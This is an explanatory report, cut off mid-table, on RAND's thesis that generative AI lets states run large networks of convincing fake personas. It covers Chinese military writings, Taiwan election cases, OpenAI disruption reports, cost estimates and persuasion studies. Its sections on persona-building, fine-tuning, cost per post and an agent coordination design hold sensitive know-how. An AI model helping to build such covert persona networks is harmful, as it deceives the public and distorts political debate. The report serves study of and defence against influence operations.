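# RAND's "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" thesis on generative AI and influence operations

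## What does the "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" thesis claim?

Social media manipulation is artificial intervention by a state or any other actor to influence discussion on social platforms. It is one form of influence operation, an organised effort to shape what a target audience believes or does. An influence operation is covert when the organiser hides its identity. The best-known covert example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Operations like this needed many people who could write like those they impersonated.

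In September 2023 five researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research institute, argued that generative AI would remove much of that need. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other media on request. The most relevant kind here is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can write and converse. In *The Rise of Generative AI* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al., 2023), the researchers warned that a state could use LLMs to run a very large network of fake people, each convincing enough to pass for an ordinary user. They called this stage "social media manipulation 3.0".

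"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" is a RAND Perspective, a format for expert opinion on a policy question. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist, and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who specialises in Chinese military writing, wrote it with Amanda Kerrigan, Lev Navarre Chao and Jackson Smith. They reasoned from what models could do at the time, other people's research and Chinese military writing, and did not run experiments or analyse captured accounts. China was their main example, but they thought Russia, Iran and technically able non-state groups could find the same uses for generative AI.

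"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" was drafted in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then lightly updated in May and published in September. It warns readers to expect parts of it to be out of date by publication. Many of the caveats about the size and cost of models stopped applying while the paper was still being written.

### The friend who sometimes talks politics

The paper treats astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support so that a view looks more widely held than it is, as the most worrying tactic. It gives the hypothetical example of a user who gets to know someone online who supports the same sports team. This acquaintance posts about last week's game and a restaurant visit with a spouse, understands the jokes, writes in the regional English of Pittsburgh or the American South, and shares photos of a camping trip and of the dog on the living-room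 rug. The acquaintance also posts an occasional political opinion, which is enough to make their views clear without looking like a campaign.

In the thesis's scenario, a social media user's online acquaintance is a persona, an invented identity with its own biography, voice, interests and posting history. Hundreds, thousands or "even millions" of the user's other acquaintances are personas too.

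Those opinions can mislead without being false or even well argued, because the user picks up from them a false impression of what other people seem to think. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" warns that a hostile government could use this method to covertly shape a country's sense of its own political conversation. Russia's effort in 2016 concentrated on key demographic groups and swing states. According to the paper, generative AI offered the potential to reach the whole United States with tailored content by 2024.

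### Three generations

Astroturfing predates generative AI, and Russia and China both practised it before 2023. To identify what was new, Marcellino and colleagues divided the history of social media manipulation by how operators make their content.

In generation 1.0, operators ran simple automated accounts, or bots, which have been active on social media since at least 2010. The bots posted a continuous stream of text, most of it written by people. They were easy to spot because the text was not tailored to individual readers and the bots could not hold a conversation.

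Generation 2.0 introduced early machine learning. Bots filled out their profiles with material from the internet, paused their activity during plausible sleeping hours and could interact a little. Deepfakes also circulated, such as the 2022 video in which Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Generation 3.0 uses generative AI to produce tailored text and images in quantity, and software also takes over some of the distribution and coordination. The boundary between the two is somewhat blurred because deepfakes also come from generative networks. The authors conceded this in a note but kept deepfakes in 2.0 because they judged the newer models substantially different.

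The RAND paper describes 3.0 as a new generation because the main improvement is in the accounts. In generation 2.0, both accounts and content improved, but content improved more. In 3.0, the leap is in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". The paper treats an LLM's ability to write better lies as an incremental gain. The radical change it describes is a huge network of accounts that look and behave like people, each with the chatter, photographs and replies that make its rare political remarks believable. Most of the network's posts would be harmless small talk, with nothing for a fact-checker to correct.

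### What was supposed to stop being hard

Before LLMs, an operator had to choose between quality and quantity. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) had described this problem in January, eight months before RAND published. Bots provided quantity, but writing for hundreds of them was laborious, so operators pasted the same text across accounts ("copypasta"), and the repetition gave them away. Twitter then changed how it picked trending topics to reduce the bots' influence, and some well-funded state propagandists moved towards better-developed personas run by humans. A misused idiom could still expose a persona, and the fake journalists on a front website belonging to Russian military intelligence gave themselves away when they began plagiarising one another.

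"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" argues that generative AI loosens four constraints on influence operations. Accounts seem more authentic because a model can write relevant replies to other users and supply custom pictures, although a long exchange might still expose the machine. Most of the human labour is no longer needed. Costs stop rising with the size of the network because the main expense is setting it up. Detection gets harder because every account can word things differently.

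The four claims partly depend on one another. Replacing human labour makes it cheaper to operate at scale. It also accounts for much of the difficulty of detection, because copypasta, the reposting of identical text, was a way to save labour. If the generated text were not good enough to post without human review, most of the other claims would fail too.

Much of this argument comes from an earlier report by Goldstein and colleagues, which RAND cites. Researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University collaborated on that report, which grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists. They argued that cheaper text would draw in more propagandists, that varied wording would hide the coordination that copypasta reveals, and that even small groups could make themselves look much larger online than they are. RAND added the generational scheme, the heavy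 emphasis on the messenger and the Chinese material.

Goldstein and colleagues also collected some early tests. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early forerunner of ChatGPT, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers later could not tell them from human ones. In another experiment researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by the later model GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and at indistinguishable rates on others. Both tests support the claim that a short text from a stranger can pass as human-written. Neither involved a persona that had to stay in character for months, as RAND's online friend would. Goldstein and colleagues described their scenarios as possible but not inevitable.

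### From a general model to a persona

An LLM works by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in a very large body of text. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" describes such models as good at "saying what might be said, based on what has been said before". This ability falls well short of knowledge, but small talk requires little more. When the RAND researchers asked ChatGPT for five tweets from fans of NASCAR motor racing in Southern American English, they thought a scrolling reader would struggle to recognise the results as synthetic.

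An operator can also adapt an existing model to a task. In few-shot prompting, the user includes a handful of examples in the request, and the model imitates them for the rest of that conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model permanently by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Building a leading model from scratch cost tens of millions of dollars or more in 2023, while adapting one was cheap, so an operator would not need to build its own. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" expected a serious adversary to fine-tune a model so that it could closely mimic a particular population.

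"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" also claims, more tentatively, that an LLM might coordinate a campaign as well as write its posts, by scheduling them and managing accounts. In 2023 this claim was based on a few research prototypes, in which LLMs had begun to show some ability to plan a course of action, try it, revise it and decide when a task was finished. Li Bicheng, a Chinese military researcher, had outlined a similar system in 2019, before the technology for it existed.

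### Making posts and getting them read

The argument depends on a distinction between content generation, which is making the posts, and content delivery, which is getting them in front of people through accounts, followers, advertising and ranking systems. Generative AI mainly affects content generation. According to the paper, Russian operators had used bot networks for delivery since at least 2012 and Chinese operators since at least 2014, but they lacked enough convincing material to post. They would still acquire fake accounts as before, which the paper does not treat as a major obstacle. It predicts that better content will also help delivery indirectly, because posts from believable accounts spread further.

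From this they drew up a forecast, tactic by tactic:

| Tactic | What it involves | RAND's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Bots for astroturfing | Many fake accounts that simulate broad agreement | Dramatic growth: unique, convincing posts become far cheaper and harder to detect |
| Algorithm gaming | Exploiting search and ranking systems | More use by large bot networks, perhaps still with human expertise |
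| Advertising | Paying to promote content | May shrink, because astroturfing becomes so much cheaper |
| Cheapfakes and recontextualised media | Simple edits, or old images in a false setting | May shrink, because custom-made media is likely to be cheaper and better |
| Memes | Shareable images and slogans | Unclear: faster to produce, but good ones may need human insight |
| Misleading infographics | Professional-looking but inaccurate charts | Unclear, for the same reason |

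A second version of the table, for Taiwan, adds tactics such as impersonation and flooding comment sections. Automated text would help with all of them.

The prediction about advertising looks like the weakest one. Advertisers pay for reach, which generative AI does little to supply. If everyone can produce good posts for almost nothing, operators may well find that attention is scarce and pay more for it.

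### A worked cost example

The saving is lopsided, as a rough calculation shows. A campaign with 1,000 fake American accounts that each published 100 short posts would need 100,000 posts.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reported wages and quotas at Russian operations to estimate that a human-written post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44. He put a post at about 40 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, and GPT-4 cost $0.00006 a token at the time. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. We assume that the model reads 500 tokens of instructions and context before each post.

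Accounts and audiences also cost money. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a December 2025 announcement from the University of Cambridge, reports that text-message verification for a new American account costs $0.26 on average. As a guide to the price of real followers, *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found social media accounts on sale for a total of $366.7 million, with a claimed 2.6 billion followers, or about 14 cents per follower. This estimate assumes that the operator wants 100,000 followers.

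| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text by human writers | 100,000 posts at $0.44 | $44,000 |
| Text by a model, 2023 | 4 million tokens written, at GPT-4's price | $240 |
| Text by a model, 2026 | 50 million tokens read, 4 million written | about $15 |
| Verifying the accounts | 1,000 at $0.26 | $260 |
| An existing audience | 100,000 followers at 14 cents | about $14,000 |

Text goes from being the largest expense to the smallest. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is cheaper than OpenAI's model and would bring the bill to about $8, based on the April 2026 prices of $0.14 and $0.28 per million tokens recorded by Simon Willison, a programmer who follows model releases on his blog.

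The account price covers only verification, and an operator pays it again whenever a platform deletes an account. It also varies widely by country, and a thousand accounts would cost $4,930 in Japan. The follower price is the sellers' asking price, which is sometimes inflated, and those followers signed up for different content. Still, $260 is not much money for a government, which fits RAND's view that accounts are not a major obstacle.

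Fake engagement is also cheap, while the attention of real people is expensive. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence tested the market in 2025. It bought more than 100,000 fake engagements from over 30,000 accounts for about €252, according to PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*.

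The $15 also assumes that nobody reads the posts before they go out. Goldstein and colleagues gave a simple test for when a model saves money despite human checking. If *p* is the share of drafts that are usable, the model wins when

(posts a person can review per hour) ÷ (posts a person can write per hour) > 1/*p*

If one draft in five is usable, a model saves money only when reviewing a draft is more than five times as fast as writing one. Musser found that a model needs to produce usable drafts only about a quarter of the time to pay for itself, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70%. In the example above, if reviewing is four times as fast as writing and 80% of drafts are usable, the text costs about $13,800. The near-free figure therefore applies to full automation, which Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns were unlikely to choose.

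### The limits the authors set

Marcellino and colleagues gave a section of their paper to limitations, and the technical ones have aged badly. In February 2023, they wrote, LLMs could take in two to four pages of text at a time, and by May eight pages or reportedly even 40. They contrasted this with a human reader, who can follow the whole of *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2026 Doubleword, a company that hosts AI models, lists a version of DeepSeek V4-Flash with room for a million tokens, enough for all of *The Lord of the Rings* with space to spare. Cost has gone the same way, at least for running a model. (Training a new leading one is still expensive.)

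"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" also pointed to errors in generated images, such as hands with seven fingers, but expected image generators to improve quickly. Extra fingers are no longer a reliable sign that an image is AI-generated. The NATO centre used a picture from the AI image generator Nano Banana for the cover of its report on fake engagement.

"Social Media Manipulation 3.0" includes one more technical caveat, that there is "no understanding involved" in an LLM, only statistics about words. That claim is still open to philosophical argument. In practice, it meant that attentive readers would often notice something off. This limit has mostly gone, and companies now sell these models as agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The thesis doesn't depend on LLMs understanding anything, because it only requires accounts that pass as human.

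The caveats about people have held up better. The authors wrote that good content is necessary for successful manipulation but not sufficient, and that a model's messages are not guaranteed to resonate. They doubted that generative AI was much good at designing a campaign or judging whether it had worked. They were also unsure how much effect influence campaigns have, however convincing the accounts. Some research had found effects of unclear size and duration, and other work had found that campaigns fail to shift strongly held opinions. They acknowledged that, overall, "we do not have clarity on how serious the threat is."

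A month later, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino restated the case more confidently in TIME's *The U.S. Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023). They wrote that the impact of China's manipulation "will be" greater in volume and much cheaper, and that an operator need only "build it once" and let it fill the web. A year later, the summary of a recorded RAND briefing by Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan, *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare* (2024), returned to "could".

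Even the article conceded that a large pro-Beijing network Meta had recently exposed still seemed to be the work of humans, with marginal results. The Perspective said plainly that it had no evidence Beijing was yet using generative AI to produce and publish social media posts. It added that no one had definitively proved a connection between pro-China content and the Chinese government, although independent researchers, the platforms and several governments agreed that Beijing was running such campaigns. For China, then, the 2023 thesis was a forecast based on what the models could do and what Chinese military researchers had written that they wanted.

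## Did China want this capability, and has it used it?

The evidence that China wanted this capability comes mostly from Chinese military journals. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and its first duty is to keep the party in power. That duty includes shaping public opinion, in peacetime as well as in war. Marcellino and colleagues describe Base 311 as the only PLA unit dedicated to public opinion, psychological and legal warfare.

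In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Base 311 researchers published what the RAND team considered a how-to guide for manipulating Facebook. They listed their employer as a broadcasting company, a well-known front for the unit. They advised joining an existing online community, chatting about harmless non-political topics without attracting much notice, and introducing the political message when the moment was right. RAND's sports-fan friend uses almost exactly this method, except that in 2018 a person would have had to do the chatting.

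PLA researchers routinely complained that the army lacked staff with strong foreign language skills and a feel for other cultures. Software could already translate the text. The RAND team thought the harder problem was the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, because it also kept Chinese operators from learning enough about American society to imitate it. LLMs such as ChatGPT offered a way around this lack of knowledge.

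By spring 2023 the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, was discussing ChatGPT. Hu Xiaofeng, a senior researcher, wrote that it could produce fake news and fake emails and imitate human styles of writing. Other contributors were less keen. One article said full military use of generative AI was some way off, because of insufficient training data and distrust of systems nobody can inspect. Another warned that ChatGPT would subtly promote Western values to Chinese users.

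*Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, testimony to a US congressional commission by Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), who also co-wrote the RAND paper, includes the passage closest to RAND's thesis. The passage comes from an April 2023 article co-written by a researcher at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA. The article argued that bots with personalities and opinions could hold long conversations and "become invisible on the Internet". A 2022 article by PLA researchers instead called for bots to carry out "information bombing" and drown out an enemy's social networks, which relies on volume rather than subtlety.

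### Li Bicheng's design

Li Bicheng went furthest towards a working plan. Since at least 2016 he had led research into an operational system for what PLA authors call "online public opinion struggle". He lists a university as his employer, but the RAND team judged that he probably kept his military ties. He complained that existing bots' posts ignored differences of personality, occupation and age, so platforms easily found and deleted them. The bots also could not answer simple biographical questions about themselves, according to Defense One's *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan*.

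In 2019 Li and his co-authors, one of them from Base 311, proposed a system with five capabilities:

1. It receives orders, and a picture of current public opinion, from a command centre.
2. It picks a text-generation model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and writes posts with certain character traits.
3. It adjusts its timing and methods as opinion online changes.
4. It publishes the posts according to each account's set habits.
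5. It coordinates several AI agents doing the same work.

The second step was beyond the technology of 2019. Marcellino and colleagues argued that LLMs had since made it possible and might also help with the last three. Li was still working with older tools. His January 2023 paper on putting emotion into generated text used a version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018.

These writings show that some PLA researchers understood the technique, wanted it and saw early on that LLMs might supply it. The Base 311 guide is probably the strongest evidence, because its authors belonged to a unit that could act on their advice, and Taiwan accused the PLA of running fake accounts around its elections that same year. But journal articles don't establish that the PLA ordered or funded this work. Much of what PLA authors wrote about ChatGPT concerned the danger that the United States would use it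 against China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that his research mainly covers the inputs to Chinese manipulation rather than the outputs.

The RAND team also did not know whether the CCP would let a machine depart from the party's domestic propaganda themes, even abroad. Covert Chinese campaigns had mostly stuck to those themes, but a persona that could never depart from them would be unconvincing as an American.

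RAND returned to Li in October 2024 with a 183-page study, *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*. Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues traced China's interest in foreign social media through a revival of online propaganda from 2013, early experiments in manipulation in 2017 and 2018, and a "full embrace" from 2019. They drew on more than 220 Chinese-language journal articles, according to NTD's *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*. They found that Li's AI system kept a role for people. RAND's newsletter, *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), described China's results as limited so far. But the study concluded, as the 2023 paper had not, that generative AI was already improving Chinese manipulation.

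### Taiwan as the test

Taiwan was the obvious place to check the forecast because Beijing claims the island and has used social media to interfere in its politics since at least 2016. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told reporters in September 2023 that Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election was "logically the next target", though Defense One noted that the researchers had no specific information indicating this.

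In *Same Targets, New Playbooks* (April 2024), Microsoft's threat analysts reported that Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network of fake accounts, had posted a suspected AI-generated audio clip on the day of Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election. In the clip, Terry Gou, a businessman who had already left the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. YouTube removed it before it reached many people. It was the first time Microsoft had seen a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. However, the clip was the kind of forged message that RAND classes as generation 2.0, and it did not require large numbers of believable messengers. In his testimony less than three weeks after the vote, Beauchamp-Mustafaga saw "some adoption" of generative AI by Chinese state actors but no direct evidence that the PLA was using it for influence operations.

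A case from Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026 is much closer to what RAND described. Barnes (2026), in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, a New York Times story in Portuguese translation, described AI-driven fake accounts that were apparently controlled by groups aligned with the Chinese government. The accounts started with food, animals, celebrities or sexually suggestive pictures and later moved on to politics. The research came from Vanderbilt University, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026).

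Taiwanese officials described the same pattern on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. In AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report, one official said that accounts posed as ordinary Taiwanese interested in, say, fortune-telling. One day, the official said, they began attacking candidates and announced that they were too disappointed to vote. Taiwan flagged nearly 2,700 accounts.

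Meta described the accounts differently. It called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers. It removed them, though its systems had already disabled many. The official may have had other accounts in mind, or Taiwan may have caught a batch before it was ready for use. Either way, the accounts were poorly disguised, since 74% of 2,400 accounts in one government report gave their location as China.

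Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, studied other suspected China-linked accounts on Threads. Posts from 100 of them drew more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

AI video was the other main find. BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter found a China-linked network that had published more than 500 fake videos attacking the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, with tens of millions of views (洪, 2026, *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*). The most widely shared one put the face of Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. These videos, too, are forged messages. Many of the accounts that spread them claimed to be in Taiwan but wrote some posts in simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. RAND had named this same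 mistake in 2023 as one that generative AI would help to fix.

At least one Chinese content farm, a website that mass-produces articles, has evidently used AI to adapt text for Taiwanese readers. In *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, Jao (2026) describes a post on the site that still contained a line of an AI prompt. The prompt asked for a rewrite in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the editing history. Jao also describes a China-based network, disrupted by Meta, that seems to have worked by hand and paid about $15,000 for advertising. RAND had expected advertising to shrink as astroturfing became cheaper.

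The overall volume also rose. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48%. That figure does not separate AI-written material from the rest. UNN's *Правляча партія Тайваню здобула найкращий результат за десятиліття* (2026) reports that the ruling party later won 10 of the 22 races, double its total four years earlier, though nobody knows how it would have done without the campaign against it.

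### GoLaxy and the firms that sell manipulation

Most of RAND's evidence of intent concerned the army, but later evidence points to contractors and the police. In August 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Vanderbilt published an archive of the documents. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Benson and Vanderbilt's Brett Goldstein (not the Goldstein who led the 2023 report on language models), describes the company as harvesting data, building precise profiles of people and spreading AI-driven propaganda at scale. The Times also reported campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or doing psychological profiling, and said it had done no work on Hong Kong or other elections.

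The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy was trying to build but weaker evidence of what worked, since companies in this business have an incentive to impress their clients. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, read them alongside procurement records and the websites of GoLaxy's competitors. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that write and spread comments, reposts and likes on their own, but its fake accounts were at an early stage, money was short, and the company had trouble creating personas on Facebook. Ohlberg found that fully autonomous systems across the industry seemed to be "still largely in a testing phase" and that most products still relied on human operators.

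Her explanation begins with domestic politics. Chinese officials can damage their careers by letting public anger get out of hand, so thousands of government offices, along with courts, hospitals and universities, pay companies to watch what people post about them. Many of these companies also sell software for organising paid or volunteer commentators. The main features of one such product, from a firm called Beijing Wisdom Star, are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance, which are useful only if the staff are human.

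### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI can see inside some influence operations because their operators used ChatGPT. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

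The user's other reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the CCP. They mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere, so OpenAI estimated at least hundreds of staff, with thousands of fake accounts. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork, mostly with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. Much of the work was harassment. Operators filed thousands of false complaints to get a dissident's account restricted, spread a fake obituary of another, and claimed to have posed as US immigration officials to frighten a third.

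The status reports were written for a boss, so their author had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI could not confirm everything in them, but it found a rare hashtag from the Takaichi plan on several platforms, along with other matching traces. Engagement was very low. By late November, no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. By the user's own count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

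OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. The first posed as Americans angry about data centres and electricity prices. Its operators seem to have worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. In a planning document about Facebook, they stressed building trustworthy "daily life personas" with lifestyle content and having the accounts interact so that engagement looked natural. This approach resembles the one in the 2018 Base 311 guide, with the addition of a chatbot. The operators also planned to buy Facebook ads. The second cluster, whose vocabulary suggested a link to the police, produced short comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy.

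OpenAI grades many operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One to Category Six according to how far material spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. Its 2026 ratings give China little to boast about:

| Operation | Origin | Rating | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" | Probably China | One | Little or no engagement |
| "Cyber special operations" | China | None given | Mostly negligible reach, some harm claimed to dissidents |
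| "Fish Food" | Probably Russia | Top of Three | Wide spread on X and Telegram |
| "No Bell" | Probably Russia | Low Four | Articles on African news sites |
| "Trolling Stone" | Several countries | Low Four | Articles on Argentine news sites |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Iran | Four | Nearly 100 articles under false names |
| "Dark Clark" | Russia | Five | False claims that drew official denials |

(The June report gives a single rating, after its account of the second cluster, so it is a little unclear how carefully OpenAI assessed the first.)

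The last two operations come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026. They were the first that the company considered high-impact, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed articles under their names. The Russian operation, the most successful on the list, ran a fake research centre in Latin America and depended heavily on real people. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and to write updates for their bosses.

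### Has AI replaced the workers?

RAND expected generative AI to replace most of the human labour in these campaigns, but it has not done so in the Chinese cases on record. The police operation had hundreds of staff, most commercial systems still need operators, and the accounts behind the Taiwanese videos posted mainly during office hours.

One reason may be that China was never very short of people. Ohlberg notes that the Communist Youth League alone has organised 20 million part-time volunteer commentators, and the 2023 paper acknowledged that it was unclear how far a lack of labour had held Beijing back. China did lack people who could write convincingly in other languages, and AI does seem to help with that. Both of the June clusters gave ChatGPT instructions in Chinese and got English comments back, and the second also asked for Italian and Japanese. AI has probably replaced some translators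 but not the other staff.

This could change quickly. The February report names DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which were already old by 2026, and newer models are much better at doing long tasks alone. Simulations suggest that coordination need not be an obstacle either. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando and colleagues put AI agents with a shared propaganda goal on a simulated social network. The agents coordinated almost as much when they were only told who their teammates were as when they could discuss and vote on a strategy. That makes Li's fifth capability look feasible, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it.

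The known cases also probably overrepresent clumsy operations. OpenAI mainly sees its own users, and it learned about the police operation only because one official used its service for help with his paperwork. A team that used DeepSeek for both its posts and its reports would have stayed out of OpenAI's view. Other investigators relied on mistakes such as a leftover prompt, the wrong characters or a location set to China. A network as good as the one RAND described would make fewer of these mistakes. The known cases are reasonable evidence that much Chinese manipulation remains labour-intensive and crude, but much weaker evidence that nothing better exists.

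## Do more convincing fake accounts change what people think?

Even if investigators can't detect a network of fake accounts, RAND's scenario works only if people see the posts, take the accounts for separate human beings and conclude that a view is more common than it is. The damage grows if those people then change their own minds, or if politicians respond to a public mood that doesn't exist. Researchers have tested some of these steps thoroughly and others hardly at all.

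### The critics' case

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They expected more false content to make little difference because people already had access to far more of it than they read. They also expected little effect from better-made content, since producers of misinformation could already make convincing fakes and often succeeded without them. They doubted that AI could persuade people by tailoring messages to each reader, because the evidence for tailoring was thin and the message would still have to reach that reader.

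Later experiments support them on tailoring. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that messages tailored to the recipient were little more persuasive than a single generic one. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a very large British study of 19 language models, in which packing answers with facts made the models more persuasive, while personalising the answers had little effect.

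RAND's claim depends on more believable accounts rather than more persuasive lies, so much of this doesn't address it. RAND did expect tailored posts, but a persona writes like a Pittsburgh sports fan to pass as one, and that can work even if the posts aren't matched to the reader's age or politics.

The objection about quantity does apply to RAND's thesis. A thousand fake accounts that agree with one another create no impression of agreement if nobody reads their posts. In his 2026 article, Simon called persuasiveness the "easy" part and said the difficulty was getting someone's attention.

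### Getting seen

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that getting misinformation into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI doesn't lower the cost of distributing it. They thought public debate focused too much on malicious uses of AI in general, but accepted that AI might help propagandists sound more at home in another culture.

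Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an AI-generated image that seemed to show the Pentagon after a bombing and briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into one another. But the account that posted it had a blue tick, which made it look like a news organisation, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted it. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that AI was not the important factor, since an old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect. That seems right. The hoax also fits RAND's idea that a plausible messenger matters more than the message, although the tick made this account plausible, rather than an AI-written life story.

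OpenAI later came across something close to a natural experiment, in the Russian operation it named "Fish Food". A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account:

| | Followers | Views of the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed tweet | over 600,000 | over 150,000 |
| Least-viewed tweet | 827 | 57 |

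OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets is a tiny sample, and because AI wrote all of them, the comparison doesn't show how human-written tweets would have done. It does show that using AI to write the text isn't enough to attract an audience.

AI persuasion also looks much less cheap once the cost of reaching people is included. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning on both getting a message to voters and getting them to accept it. According to Simon, it put the cost at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. That saving of roughly a quarter to a half is worth having, but it is far smaller than the fall in the cost of producing text.

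Operators do have ways to reach an audience. Kapoor and Narayanan observed that on platforms such as TikTok, where an algorithm picks what people see, a post's reach depends on its content rather than its creator. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI does nothing for distribution, because an operator who can make 500 videos cheaply gets 500 chances for the algorithm to promote one. A fake account can also reach people by commenting under somebody else's popular post, and comment sections may be a better place to fake agreement. The accounts that Doublethink Lab studied on Threads show that reach is possible, though most known Chinese operations had very little.

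People can also see a post without it affecting them. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that studies of Russia's fake accounts in 2016 had detected no meaningful effect on attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is awkward for the 3.0 thesis, because the people running those accounts could already write and converse without AI. "Social Media Manipulation 3.0" also expresses doubts about impact, but RAND would presumably reply that a few thousand hand-run accounts are a small share of anyone's acquaintances, and that AI could run many more.

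### How well AI argues

The evidence that AI can change minds in conversation is now very strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared their changes in rating with those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

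The human persuaders were skilled. One group came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

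| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

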